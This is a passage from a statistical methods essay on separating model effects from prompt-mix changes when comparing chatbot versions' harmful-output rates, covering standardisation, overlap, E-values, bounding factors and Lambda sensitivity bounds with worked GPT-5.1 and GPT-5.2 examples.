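Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used standardisation on real conversations in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, an audit of companion chatbots. They analysed 386 conversations that 110 people had with GPT-4.1, one a week for up to four weeks. They used a language model to sort each user message into one of five states: distress with an external cause, internal distress, seeking help, expressing a belief, or none of these. They sorted the replies into seven types. Over the four weeks, the share of replies that mainly asked a follow-up question fell by 6.2 percentage points.

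The fall might have happened because people's states changed, for example if they brought fewer troubles to the chatbot as the weeks passed. Chu and colleagues recalculated each week's rates with the five states held at their week-one proportions, and the fall was practically the same, at 6.3 points. Replies that set a boundary, pushed back or referred the user elsewhere became more common, and 97% of that rise remained after the same adjustment. The mix of states showed no detectable change over the study (p = 0.578).

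The audit rules out a change in the mix of the five states as the main explanation for the decline, but this does not show that the model changed. If OpenAI did not alter GPT-4.1 during the study, the whole decline must have come from the model's inputs, which makes it a prompt effect under the two-part identity. The chatbot kept a memory between sessions, so by week four it was replying with three weeks of history that it had lacked at the start. People may also have changed how much they disclosed within the same state. Chu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, although they think the one such change they could measure would have hidden part of the decline. The five categories were too coarse to detect such changes in the model's inputs, and standardising by topic or language has the same weakness.

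### Prompts with no counterpart in the other log

Adjustment also needs overlap, or positivity, which means each kind of prompt in the target population must have some chance of going to either version. If the old traffic contains Swahili prompts and the new log has none, the new version has no Swahili rate to put into the weighted average.

When one version replaces another, the two have no overlap in dates. If a company moves every user to the new version on 1 June, the propensity score given the date is 0 for every prompt in May and 1 for every prompt in June. The analyst can standardise by topic but not by date, so the effect of the release can't be separated from the effects of anything else that changed with the date. *Positivity* (2022) classes this as a problem of identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine the effect. Running both versions during the same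 weeks would restore the overlap.

A release that allows a new use breaks overlap in only one direction. Suppose the new version can control a web browser, and browser tasks make up 10% of its traffic. If the target population is the old traffic, these tasks get a weight of zero and do not affect the comparison. If the target is the new traffic, the analyst needs the old version's rate on browser tasks, which does not exist. If browser tasks produced 200 harmful responses per 100,000, they would add 20 per 100,000 to the overall rate, and reweighting the old log could not show how much of that 20 was due to the model and how much to the prompts. The effect of a hysterectomy is similarly undefined for people born without a uterus, a parallel given in *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*.

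Some kinds of prompt could occur in both logs but happen to be rare in one. Suppose the old log of a million prompts has 5,000 in some language and the new log has 10. Each of the 10 then carries a weight of 500, and a single harmful response among them raises the standardised rate by 50 per 100,000, more than the old version's entire rate. More data would solve this. Dropping the language would too, but the comparison would then cover a narrower population than the analyst set out to study.

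### Adjusting for the text itself

Topic labels are crude summaries of prompts, but a developer usually has the full text. A model version's response depends only on the inputs it receives and some randomness of its own. If the log stores all of those inputs, two identical entries have the same chance of producing a harmful response from a given version, whatever the senders intended. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) relies on this property to evaluate models from usage data, but only for single-round generation. Over several rounds, the output can depend on the user's unrecorded state even when the recorded context is the same.

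Adjusting for the full text would therefore leave no hidden prompt difference that could affect the next response, but it would also remove the overlap, because hardly any long prompt appears word for word in both logs. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) describes this conflict and proposes a text representation that keeps what affects confounding and discards enough of the rest to allow comparison.

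Words unrelated to harm can make weighting less reliable. Summer prompts mention summer films, recent news and perhaps the new model's name, so a classifier can identify almost perfectly which log each prompt came from. This pushes the propensity scores towards 0 and 1, even though a film title may have nothing to do with harm. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) suggests selecting only the words that carry confounding information. This is harder when the outcome is rare, because 60 harmful responses provide little data for learning which words matter.

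Another approach is to match prompts that have similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. The embedding would stand in for the user's intent. *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference* (2019) adapts embeddings for this kind of adjustment, on the explicit assumption that the text fully captures the confounding.

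How badly this assumption fails depends on what the analyst means by harm. A burglar and a tenant who has lost a key may both ask how to open a particular lock. Their prompts have the same embedding, and a grader is equally likely to label either response harmful. Their different intentions don't affect a rate based on transcripts, but they greatly affect the damage done in the world. No embedding of the prompt can reveal those intentions.

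Embeddings can also fail for the transcript-based rate. A request for forbidden instructions disguised as a short story may have an embedding close to that of an innocent short story, because the two share most of their words and a general theme. The few words that decide whether a model responds harmfully may barely change the embedding. If disguised requests become more common after a release, matching on embeddings could miss much of the change.

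### What the logs leave out

Intent is hard to record even when it affects the wording. A topic label such as "medication" covers both a nurse checking a dose and someone planning an overdose. If prompts from people planning overdoses become more common within the topic, the harmful-output rate can rise under any model. Vulnerability is also hard to record, and it affects how much harm a reply does. The same reply may do more damage to a person in crisis, but a grader who reads only the transcript may see no sign of the crisis.

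Account histories are also incomplete. A person whose requests keep getting refused may open a second account, or may arrive with wordings that worked on a competitor's product. Either way, the log shows a new account with no history. Adjusting for account age would then group this experienced user with beginners, which could make the comparison between model versions worse.

People who refuse to let a company use their data may be missing from the analysis, as they were from OpenAI's replay study. Their absence would matter less if it were constant. Suppose 5% of prompts come from people who get harmful responses at a rate of 410 per 100,000 prompts, and the rest come from people who get them at a rate of 10 per 100,000, so the overall rate is 30 per 100,000. If half of the first group opts out between two releases, the logged rate falls to about 20 per 100,000, even though the model and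 what people ask it haven't changed.

When several versions are available at once, users choose among them for reasons the log may not record. Jin and Syrgkanis give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and then rates its summaries favourably. In coding, a project's difficulty may affect both which assistant a developer uses and whether the assistant's fix works. In comparisons of harmful-output rates, people looking for forbidden material may move to whichever version has a reputation for providing it.

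A company can also choose the model, by routing conversations that look sensitive to a more cautious one. That model then receives the riskiest prompts and may have the highest harmful-output rate of the company's models. If the log records the signals behind each routing decision, the analyst can adjust for them. But if every conversation above some threshold goes to the cautious model, the other models have no conversations above that threshold to compare with it.

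The effects of world events are the hardest to separate from those of fully replacing one model version with another. A war or an election can make hateful prompts more common within the same topic, language and account age, and we cannot adjust for the date. The prompt-mix factors from replay combine recorded and hidden changes. Williams and colleagues published only aggregate rates, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of each factor would have been removed by standardising by topic or language.

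### Prompts that the version helped to cause

Prompts can depend partly on the version being tested, because a conversation's history contains that version's earlier replies, and users learn from those replies what to ask next. Suppose two versions start with identical users, but the new version complies more readily. By the time a grader samples the conversations, 1% have turned explicit under the old version and 3% under the new one. Both versions respond harmfully at a rate of 1,000 per 100,000 in explicit conversations and 10 per 100,000 in the rest, so their overall rates are about 20 and 40 per 100,000. An analyst who standardises on whether the conversation is explicit will find no difference, even though the new version's earlier replies caused the overall rate to double.

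Adjusting for something that the version influenced can also bias the comparison in the opposite direction. If the old version discourages explicit talk, mostly determined users will have explicit conversations with it, while casual users will also have them with the new version. Among explicit conversations, the new version's users are then milder on average, so it may look safer than it is. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes both problems for medical exposures that change over time. The usual remedy is g-methods, which model how the influenced variable develops instead of holding it fixed. These methods need good records from every stage, and hidden differences can still bias their results.

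The analyst therefore has to decide which effect to measure. The next-response effect compares the versions on the same histories, for one reply each. It is the model effect from the two-part identity. The total effect of deployment also includes the changes in what users write because they have the new version. Let Q be the prompt population that the old version's users would have produced over the same period if they had had the new version instead. The observed change then has three parts:

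R1 − R0 = E_P0[h1 − h0] + (E_Q[h1] − E_P0[h1]) + (E_P1[h1] − E_Q[h1])

The difference in harmful-output rates between versions combines the next-response effect, users' adaptation to the new version, and everything that would have changed anyway. The total effect is the sum of the first two.

In the invented case, the safer version has a next-response effect of 24 − 30 = −6. Suppose it also writes better fiction, which leads users to darker stories, and that this alone would have raised the share of risky prompts from 2% to 3%. With that mix of prompts, its rate is 32, so adaptation adds 8. Deploying the new version therefore raises the rate from 30 to 32, even though it is safer on any given prompt. The remaining 16 points of the observed rise come from causes other than the new version.

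At least for image models, the way people adapt their prompts to the model can affect the output about as much as the change of model itself. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target image in at least ten attempts with a randomly assigned model. People with DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24% longer than people with the older DALL-E 2, and their images were closer to the target by 0.0164 on a similarity scale. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3, similarity rose by 0.0084, or 51% of the total difference. The better prompts that people wrote for DALL-E 3 accounted for another 0.0079.

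Users were randomly assigned to a model and both groups worked in the same week, so almost nothing outside the experiment could have caused the difference in prompts. The split between model effect and prompt effect still depends on the target population. The longer prompts hardly helped DALL-E 2, so the model effect on the DALL-E 3 users' prompts is about 0.0144, or 88% of the total (calculated here from the published differences).

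Jahani and colleagues studied people trying to get good images in a single session of up to 25 minutes, so their percentages cannot be applied to harmful text. People who want forbidden content may find wordings that work on a new version, or they may give up after a few refusals. This adaptation could therefore raise or lower the rate of harmful outputs, and may take weeks.

An analyst who wants the next-response effect should hold the whole history fixed, including the earlier replies. One who wants the total effect should adjust only for what the new version could not have influenced, such as when each person signed up and what they asked before the release. Even a first message can be a poor choice for this adjustment if the person has already used the new version and knows what it will do.

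## How strong would a hidden difference have to be to explain the whole change?

Statistical adjustment does not remove the effect of a hidden difference, but an analyst can calculate how strong the difference would have to be to produce the whole change if the model had stayed the same. This strength is the break-even value. If a difference that strong is hard to believe, the model probably changed too.

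Jerome Cornfield and five co-authors introduced this kind of argument in 1959, during a dispute about smoking. Smokers developed lung cancer at about nine times the rate of non-smokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that some inherited trait might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Nobody could rule this out by measurement, because nobody knew which trait to measure. Cornfield's group replied that the trait's link to smoking would have to be extraordinarily strong. *Cornfield, Epidemiology and Causality* (Greenhouse, 2009) recounts their example of an imaginary hormone X. If smoking is harmless and the hormone explains the whole ninefold difference, then smokers must be at least nine times as likely as non-smokers to produce it, and no known trait came close to that ratio.

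The epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke, in a commentary that Milo Schield quotes on a web page about Cornfield, points out that a large ratio does not prove that no hidden trait could explain the whole change. It only makes such a trait hard to find. A small ratio leaves room for many candidate traits, but it does not show that any of them is responsible. The ratios for harmful-output rates are mostly small, since the typical change between neighbouring GPT-5 versions was a factor of about 1.5.

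### One hidden feature

Suppose that each prompt either has some hidden feature or lacks it, and that a model is r times as likely to respond harmfully when the feature is present. Let b be the harmful-output rate on prompts without the feature. If a share p of the traffic has it, the overall rate is b(1 − p) + rbp, which simplifies to b[1 + (r − 1)p]. Now let the share go from p0 in the old version's traffic to p1 in the new version's, while the model stays the same. Dividing the new rate by the old one cancels b and leaves the bias factor:

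[1 + (r − 1)p1] / [1 + (r − 1)p0]

The bias factor is the prompt-mix factor that a single yes-or-no feature would produce. In the invented chatbot example, risky prompts were 101 times as likely as ordinary ones to get a harmful response, and their share rose from 2% to 5%. The bias factor is therefore (1 + 100 × 0.05) / (1 + 100 × 0.02) = 6/3 = 2, which matches the doubling calculated earlier from the rates.

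Cornfield's condition follows from the formula. If the feature has become more common, the 1s in the numerator and denominator pull the ratio towards 1, so the bias factor is smaller than p1/p0. A feature that doubles the overall rate must therefore have become more than twice as common. The bias factor also cannot exceed r, because the numerator is at most r, which it reaches when every new prompt has the feature, and the denominator is at least 1.

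Both conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A feature that doubles the chance of harm and becomes twice as common can raise the overall rate by at most a third. This figure comes from a limit that depends on both r and the change in frequency.

### The bounding factor and the E-value

The bias factor needs three inputs, and an analyst who knows nothing about the hidden feature will struggle to supply its share in either version's traffic. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, replaced the two shares with their ratio, s, which is how many times as common the feature is in one traffic as in the other. For given r and s, the bias factor grows as the feature becomes more common in both. It reaches its maximum when every prompt in one traffic has the feature and a share 1/s of the other has it. Putting p1 = 1 and p0 = 1/s into the formula gives the bounding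 factor:

rs / (r + s − 1)

For r = s = 2, the bounding factor is 4/3, the rise of a third mentioned above. For the invented chatbot, r is 101 and s is 2.5, so the bounding factor is 2.46. The true factor was 2, because risky prompts made up only 5% of the summer traffic.

Ding and VanderWeele's main result is that this limit also holds when the hidden difference has many levels or combines several features, and when its effect on harm differs between the two versions. In the general case, r is the harm rate for the kind of prompt most likely to produce harm divided by the rate for the kind least likely to, under whichever version makes that ratio larger. s is the largest ratio between any kind's frequency in one version's traffic and its frequency in the other's. The limit is also sharp, meaning that for any r and s some hidden feature would reach it.

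The words "without assumptions" in Ding and VanderWeele's title apply only to statements about how strong the hidden feature would have to be. Prompts alone can explain a ratio RR only if rs/(r + s − 1) is at least RR, and this holds without any assumption about the hidden feature. Claiming that r and s are in fact no larger than 2 is an assumption, and Ding and VanderWeele treat it as one.

Two parameters still make for an awkward summary. The E-value reduces them to one by assuming that they are equal. Setting r = s = x and requiring the bounding factor to equal RR gives x² / (2x − 1) = RR, or x² − 2RR·x + RR = 0. One solution of this quadratic is below 1 and so has no meaning here. The other is

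E-value = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

VanderWeele and Ding (2017) named this quantity the E-value in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) gives an equivalent definition that does not require the two parameters, r and s, to be equal. Under this definition, the E-value is the smallest value that the larger parameter can take among all pairs strong enough to explain the change. So if one parameter is below the E-value, the other must be above it to explain the change.

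Smoking and lung cancer provide an example of strong evidence on this scale. In a historical study that Ding and VanderWeele reanalysed, smokers had 10.73 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, with a 95% interval from 8.02 to 14.36. Suppose Fisher's trait made cancer 10.73 times as likely and was 10.73 times as common among smokers, which would just satisfy Cornfield's two conditions. The bounding factor would be 5.63, and smoking would still multiply the risk by at least 1.91. Both ratios would have to reach 20.95 to explain the whole association, or 15.52 to explain the lower end of the interval.

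A hidden feature can have one ratio above the E-value and still be too weak to explain the whole change. For an observed ratio of 3, the E-value is 5.45. A feature with ratios of 5.5 and 3.1 passes every single-number test, because one ratio is above 5.45 and both are above 3, but its bounding factor is only 2.24, which is below the observed 3. Ding and VanderWeele use this example to argue that analysts should consider the two ratios jointly.

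### A worked example from the GPT-5 series

In OpenAI's replay study, the production rate of non-violent wrongdoing fell from 23.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.1 to 13.2 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2. The sensitivity calculations below are new, and Williams and colleagues have not endorsed them.

Each rate comes from about 200,000 conversations, so the samples contained about 47 harmful responses from GPT-5.1 and 26 from GPT-5.2. The new rate is 0.56 times the old one. The E-value formula needs a ratio above 1, so analysts use the inverse when a rate falls, as *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains. The inverse here is 23.6/13.2 = 1.79. With the ratio inverted, the parameter s measures how much more common the hidden feature was in the old traffic than in the new.

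The ratio of 1.79 is uncertain because the counts are small. The standard error of its natural logarithm is about √(1/47 + 1/26), or 0.24. Multiplying this by 1.96 and taking the exponential gives 1.61. Dividing and multiplying 1.79 by 1.61 gives a 95% interval from about 1.11 to 2.88. The true uncertainty is greater if a few persistent users account for many of the harmful responses, because the calculation treats the conversations as independent.

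The E-value for the estimate is 1.79 + √(1.79 × 0.79), or about 2.97. The E-value for 1.11, the end of the interval nearer to no change, is about 1.46. A hidden feature with both ratios at 2.97 could explain the whole fall, and one with both ratios at 1.46 could reduce it to a size that sampling error might produce.

The E-value will be wrong if a ratio below 1 isn't inverted first. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (Xiang, Zhang and Feng, 2026) prints the formula with the absolute value of RR − 1, which appears to make inversion unnecessary. For a ratio of 0.56, that version gives 1.06 instead of 2.97, which would suggest that almost no hidden difference is needed to explain a substantial fall in harm. The E-values in the paper's tables for ratios below 1 are still correct, because they match the inverted calculation.

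Epidemiologists normally calculate an E-value after adjusting for age, sex and other recorded variables, so it concerns only the differences they haven't adjusted for. OpenAI published only aggregate rates, so an outside reader can't make such adjustments and has to weigh the 2.97 against the entire change in traffic.

### Why rare harms make the E-value misleading

An E-value near 3 is less reassuring than it sounds. If a hidden feature makes harm about three times as likely, it would have to become about three times rarer to explain the whole change, and few people would expect that of any important kind of prompt in a month or so. But a prompt feature can make harmful outputs far more than three times as likely, and then a smaller change in its frequency would be enough.

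Most prompts ask for things like recipes, essays or help with a spreadsheet, and have almost no chance of producing advice on fraud. A few ask for such advice outright. Williams and colleagues report that on OpenAI's challenging prompts for non-violent wrongdoing, 16.3% of GPT-5.1's responses and 7.7% of GPT-5.2's were unsafe, roughly 690 and 580 times the rates in production. Because these prompts had caused failures before, they are probably more likely to produce unsafe responses than an ordinary user's requests for forbidden help. But the production averages already include risky prompts, so a comparison with harmless prompts alone would give even larger ratios. A value of r in the thousands is quite plausible.

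When r is that large, the bounding factor rs/(r + s − 1) is almost exactly s. A feature that makes harm 5,000 times as likely only has to be about 1.79 times as common in the old traffic to explain the whole fall. The two-parameter limit then reduces to Cornfield's original condition, and the E-value, which assumes that r and s are equal, overstates how much the traffic must have changed.

A small difference in prompts could explain the whole fall in the harmful-output rate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 0.5% of GPT-5.1's prompts were risky, and that both models responded harmfully to 4.54% of risky prompts and to 0.9 in 100,000 of the others. GPT-5.1's overall rate would then be 23.6 per 100,000, as published. If 0.27% of GPT-5.2's prompts were risky, its rate would be 13.2 per 100,000, also as published. Only 23 prompts in every 10,000 would have to be different. If the risky share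 fell only to about 0.45%, the change in prompts would account for a factor of 1.11, and sampling error might have produced the rest of the fall.

This is consistent with the mathematics of the E-value, because one of the two parameters, r, is about 5,000 and so exceeds 2.97. It is a mistake to read 2.97 as the size of the change in traffic that the result could withstand.

Changes large enough do happen, as six of the 18 prompt-mix factors calculated from replay were at least 1.79 in either direction. For this fall, replay gave a prompt-mix factor of 0.88, so the prompts probably contributed little, although the interval extended down to 0.56, almost exactly the break-even point. The E-value could not have shown this because it depends only on the observed ratio.

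The E-value can also err in the opposite direction. Its formula assumes the extreme case where every prompt in one version's traffic has the hidden feature. MacLehose, Ahern and colleagues (2021) urge researchers to pay attention to this assumption in *The Importance of Making Assumptions in Bias Analysis*, and Poole (2020) makes the same objection in *Continuing the E-value's post-publication peer review*. For the fall from 23.6 to 13.2, a feature with both ratios at 2.97 would have to be present in all of GPT-5.1's prompts and about a third of GPT-5.2's, and it is hard to think of one that fits. If a feature triples the chance of harm but occurs in only a tenth of the old traffic, removing it completely would lower the rate by a factor of just 1.2. Even a feature that makes harm ten times as likely would have to be present in at least 8.8% of GPT-5.1's prompts to explain the fall.

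Relying on an E-value of 2.97 therefore overstates the risk that common features with mild effects explain the change, and understates the risk from rare features with enormous effects. The rare features matter more for forbidden content because a small share of requests probably produces most of the harm.

### What epidemiologists dispute about the E-value

Medical researchers have argued about the E-value for years, and there are two main criticisms. Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019), in *Limitations and Misinterpretations of E-Values for Sensitivity Analyses of Observational Studies*, worry that it makes people overconfident, because dozens of unknown factors with modest effects might add up to a difference that exceeds a large E-value. They also fear that such an automatic calculation "may give an excuse not to think seriously about confounding". Sander Greenland has argued for a seemingly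 opposite concern, that a low E-value can make a sound study look weak. Unmeasured factors tend to be associated with measured ones such as age and sex, so adjusting for the measured ones also removes part of the hidden confounding.

Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, show that both criticisms can be right about the same data. They used records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to study whether those who had taken certain anti-inflammatory drugs were more likely to receive a psychiatric diagnosis later. They treated the 14 background variables in the records as the complete set of confounders, which made the true risk ratio 1.15, and then pretended that some or all of these variables were missing.

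With all 14 variables missing, the observed ratio was 1.24, only about 7% too high. But the two sensitivity parameters were very large, with s at 9.93 and r at 261, so Ding and VanderWeele's method gives a lower bound of only 0.13 for the true ratio, which is too low to be useful. Adjusting for the five most influential variables cut the bias to under 1%, but the lower bound was still only 0.70. It did not rise above 1 until the analysis included 11 of the 14 variables.

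The parameters were so large because they compare the most extreme combinations of the hidden variables, however few patients have them. One combination had 261 times the risk of another, but hardly any patients had either. The problem is more extreme with prompts. If the hidden feature is the exact text of the conversation, some texts carry almost no risk and many occur in only one of the two logs, so both r and s are practically infinite. This would be true even if the two versions received prompts that were equally dangerous on average. The parameters are therefore only useful when the hidden feature is a fairly broad kind of prompt.

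VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur had proposed something similar for medicine. The analyst imagines grouping the hidden variables as coarsely as possible while keeping the bias left after adjusting for the groups acceptably small, say 3%. Sjölander and Greenland agree that this would greatly shrink the parameters, but they doubt that anyone can make sensible guesses about an imaginary grouping of unmeasured variables. This objection is weaker for chatbots because a developer, unlike an outsider, can create a real grouping by having a classifier sort stored prompts into a few bands of risk and counting the prompts in each.

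The way researchers use E-values in practice also supports the critics. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis reviewed 87 papers that reported 516 E-values. Sjölander and Greenland note that the median was 1.82 where researchers thought confounding was unlikely to affect the result and 1.88 where they thought it was likely. The E-values evidently had little to do with the judgement they were supposed to inform.

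Xiang and colleagues tested whether chatbots could do better with summaries of four medical studies. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini calculated all 11 E-values correctly without being given the formula. When asked how likely it was that unmeasured confounding explained each result, the three models gave answers that largely followed the size of the E-value. All three answered "unlikely" at 4.25 and "possibly" at around 2. Xiang and colleagues count this agreement as a success, but it is also what worried Ioannidis and his co-authors. The E-value is calculated from the observed ratio, so an answer that follows it adds little to that ratio. Anyone who judged harmful-output rates this way would trust a larger change more without checking how much the traffic had changed.

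The E-value's developers accept much of this. *Correcting Misinterpretations of the E-Value* (VanderWeele, Mathur and Ding, 2019) replies directly to Ioannidis and his co-authors, and *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) sets out how researchers should use the E-value. The developers have never proposed a cut-off between large and small E-values, because the right comparison depends on the outcome, the exposure and what the study has already adjusted for. They want researchers to name the hidden factors they have in mind and to compare the E-value with the effects of measured factors. They also want an E-value for the confidence interval, which 33 of the 87 papers had left out.

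VanderWeele and Mathur's main defence is that a crude calculation is better than not discussing unmeasured confounding at all. Of 69 comparison papers from the same journals that did not report E-values, 52 apparently did not discuss it. They also say they would be happy if the debate led researchers to use more elaborate methods instead. Their defence is a fair point about company safety reports too. A reader who sees a fall from 23.6 to 13.2 with no mention of prompts would learn something from the break-even value, provided that it came with an explanation.

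VanderWeele and Mathur are less convincing on multiple hidden factors. They concede that with several unmeasured confounders even a large E-value may be weak evidence, and that the method works best when there is only one unmeasured confounder or when the analyst has adjusted for all the known ones. If three or four important factors are missing, they think the data are probably unfit for the question. In a related paper, VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur suggested abandoning a dataset if unmeasured factors could plausibly raise the risk fivefold. Sjölander and Greenland reject that advice because in their own example the parameters were far larger and there was very little bias. For harmful outputs, a fivefold limit would rule out every comparison of production rates, including those in which the prompts barely changed.

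In at least one comparison between chatbot versions, a confounder that nobody suspected explained an entire apparently causal association, the rise in sexual content that accompanied a safer GPT-5.2. Epidemiology may have few such examples. Poole asks how often this has happened there, and MacLehose and colleagues call E-values for such unknown factors "an exercise in unwarranted paranoia". Their criticism does not carry over to chatbot comparisons, where an example is already known.

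### A table instead of a single number

Ding and VanderWeele consider a table of many values of r and s the most informative way to present the analysis, and the break-even figures the least that a study should report. Quinlan (2019), in *Sensitivity analyses in observational research*, calls showing a grid of values the "array approach" and finding the strength needed to remove the result the "rule-out approach".

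The table is even more useful for harmful outputs, because r and s are very unlikely to be equal. Each entry below is a bounding factor, the largest factor by which a hidden feature of that strength could change the rate. The entries in bold are large enough to explain the whole fall in non-violent wrongdoing.

| How much likelier harm is with the feature (r) | s = 1.25 | s = 1.5 | s = 2 | s = 3 | s = 5 |
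|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.20 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.50 | **1.80** | **2.14** |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.43 | **1.82** | **2.50** | **3.57** |
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.49 | **1.98** | **2.94** | **4.81** |
| 5,000 | 1.25 | 1.50 | **2.00** | **3.00** | **5.00** |

The E-value corresponds to a point just short of the entry for r = 3 and s = 3. The E-value alone doesn't show that an s of only 2 is also enough once r reaches 10. Even the weakest combination in the table reaches 1.11, the end of the sampling interval closest to no change, so a very small hidden difference would make the fall compatible with no improvement in the model. By contrast, in Ding and VanderWeele's table for smoking, smoking still at least doubled the risk of lung cancer under the strongest combination, with both ratios at 10.

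They recommend including values of at least 5 for both parameters. For forbidden content, the range of r should extend into the thousands, while the interesting values of s are mostly between 1 and 3. The rows differ considerably below r = 10, but the last two are almost the same, so an analyst who is confident that r is large does not need to know it precisely.

If the analyst has some idea of how common the feature is, the bias factor gives a tighter answer than the table. For example, with r = 100 and s = 2, the bounding factor is 1.98. But if the feature made up 0.5% of the old traffic and 0.25% of the new, the actual factor would be 1.495/1.2475, or about 1.20, which is far too small to explain the fall. With r = 5,000 and the same shares, it would be 1.93, so knowing that a feature is rare helps only when its effect on harm is not too extreme.

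An outsider usually knows neither the share nor r, and can justify only a very high upper limit on r. In that case the answer depends only on s, and the most useful question is how much more or less common any broad kind of prompt could have become between the two versions. The sensitivity parameter Lambda limits this change and can be set without a value for r.

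## What range of model effects remains if hidden differences are limited?

An analyst can use lambda (Λ), a limit on hidden differences between the prompts, to turn two observed rates into a range of possible model effects. For example, setting Λ to 1.5 assumes that no hidden kind of prompt was more than 1.5 times as common in one version's traffic as in the other's. This assumption sets a highest and a lowest rate that the new version could have had on the old prompts. Without such an assumption, the logs are consistent with almost any model effect.

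### Bounds without any assumption

Around 1990, the economist Charles Manski worked out how to bound an average when some outcomes are missing for unknown reasons. His method computes the average twice, first with every missing outcome set to its lowest possible value and then with every one set to its highest. The true average must lie between the two results. For harm, these values are 0 (no missing response is harmful) and 1 (all of them are).

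The rate of non-violent wrongdoing fell from 23.6 per 100,000 under GPT-5.1 to 13.2 under GPT-5.2. In production, GPT-5.2 never answered the prompts that GPT-5.1 received, so all of its outcomes on those prompts are missing. Manski's bounds on its rate for those prompts therefore run from 0 to 100,000 per 100,000.

If the target population is an equal mix of the two versions' traffic, each version's outcomes are known for only half of it. GPT-5.2's rate on the mix lies between 6.6 and 50,006.6 per 100,000, and GPT-5.1's lies between 11.8 and 50,011.8. The model effect could then be anything from a fall of about 50,005 per 100,000 to a rise of about 49,995, compared with an observed fall of 10.4.

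On such a mix, the range for a yes-or-no outcome is always 100,000 per 100,000 responses wide and includes zero, so these bounds can never show which version is safer. They are more informative for common outcomes. If one version failed on 5% of its prompts and the other on 95%, the version that failed on 95% could be safer by at most 5 percentage points. When harm occurs about once in 10,000 responses, the bounds rule out almost nothing.

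Recorded variables can narrow worst-case bounds without a sensitivity parameter. *A simple sensitivity analysis method for unmeasured confounders via linear programming* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) limits the analysis to weights that make the recorded variables match the target population, and adding variables narrows the bounds. This would help little with rare harm. If the new version gave one harmful response within a topic, the weights could assign that topic's whole share of the old prompts to that response, and the topics would still match.

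### What Lambda limits

The statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed a way between assuming nothing and assuming that no hidden difference exists. He introduced it in 2006, and it is now known as the marginal sensitivity model. Let x be a prompt's recorded variables and u some hidden feature. Given x alone, the prompt has certain odds of having gone to the new version instead of the old one. Learning u may change those odds, and the model assumes that it changes them by a factor of at most Λ in either direction:

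1/Λ ≤ (odds of the new version given x and u) / (odds of the new version given x) ≤ Λ

Bayes' rule turns this into a statement about traffic. The odds given x and u equal the odds given x, multiplied by P(u | x, new) / P(u | x, old). Dividing by the odds given x leaves

P(u | x, new) / P(u | x, old)

This ratio compares how common the hidden feature is in the new traffic with how common it is in the old, among prompts with the same recorded values. In *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding*, Tan (2022) explains that he designed the model to limit this kind of ratio directly.

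In the invented chatbot example, risky prompts rose from 2% of the traffic in spring to 5% in summer, a ratio of 2.5. If each log holds a million prompts, 50,000 of the 70,000 risky ones went to the new version, so the odds that a risky prompt went there are 2.5 to 1. The same odds for all prompts are 1 to 1, so the odds ratio is also 2.5. Doubling the size of the new log would double both odds and leave their ratio unchanged. Ordinary prompts fell from 98% to 95%, a factor of only 1.03, so the example needs a Λ of 2.5.

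In *Sharp Bounds for Generalized Causal Sensitivity Analysis*, Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023) similarly interpret the model as a limit on how far the distribution of hidden variables may shift. As in Ding and VanderWeele's method, u can have many levels or combine several features.

### From Lambda to a range of rates

Let p be the new version's harmful-output rate on its own prompts of some recorded type, and q its unknown rate on old prompts of the same type. Tan proves that limiting the ratio for a hidden feature is equivalent to limiting it for the outcome itself. The analyst can therefore treat "would get a harmful response from the new version" as the hidden feature. A share p of the new prompts has this feature and a share q of the old ones, so q/p must lie between 1/Λ and Λ. The remaining prompts must obey the same limit, so (1 − q)/(1 − p) must also lie between 1/Λ and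 Λ. Solving both conditions for q gives

max(p/Λ, 1 − Λ(1 − p)) ≤ q ≤ min(Λp, 1 − (1 − p)/Λ)

Suppose Λ is 2 and the new version responds harmfully to 60% of its prompts. Then q can be at most 80%, because the harmless share can fall by no more than half, from 40% to 20%. Doubling the harmful share doesn't give a useful limit, since the result is over 100%. The lowest possible value of q is 30%, half of 60%.

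This second restriction affects the upper limit only when p is above 1/(Λ + 1), which is one third when Λ is 2. Production rates of forbidden content are thousands of times smaller, so their range is p/Λ to Λp.

A small class of risky prompts that produces nearly all the harm can come close to these limits, as it could with the bounding factor. For rare harm, limiting Λ to 1.5 therefore gives the same range as assuming a prompt-mix factor between 1/1.5 and 1.5. Λ has the advantage of describing how often prompts occur, which people can sometimes count without running a model.

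The two rates in the running example come from Williams and colleagues, and the ranges in the table are new calculations based on those rates. The model factor is the rate GPT-5.2 might have had on GPT-5.1's traffic, divided by GPT-5.1's own rate of 23.6. The last column widens each range at both ends, using the 95% sampling interval calculated for the E-value.

| Λ | GPT-5.2's rate on the old traffic, per 100,000 | Model factor | Model factor with sampling error |
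|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.2 | 0.56 | 0.35 to 0.90 |
| 1.1 | 12.0 to 14.5 | 0.51 to 0.62 | 0.32 to 0.99 |
| 1.25 | 10.6 to 16.5 | 0.45 to 0.70 | 0.28 to 1.13 |
| 1.5 | 8.8 to 19.8 | 0.37 to 0.84 | 0.23 to 1.35 |
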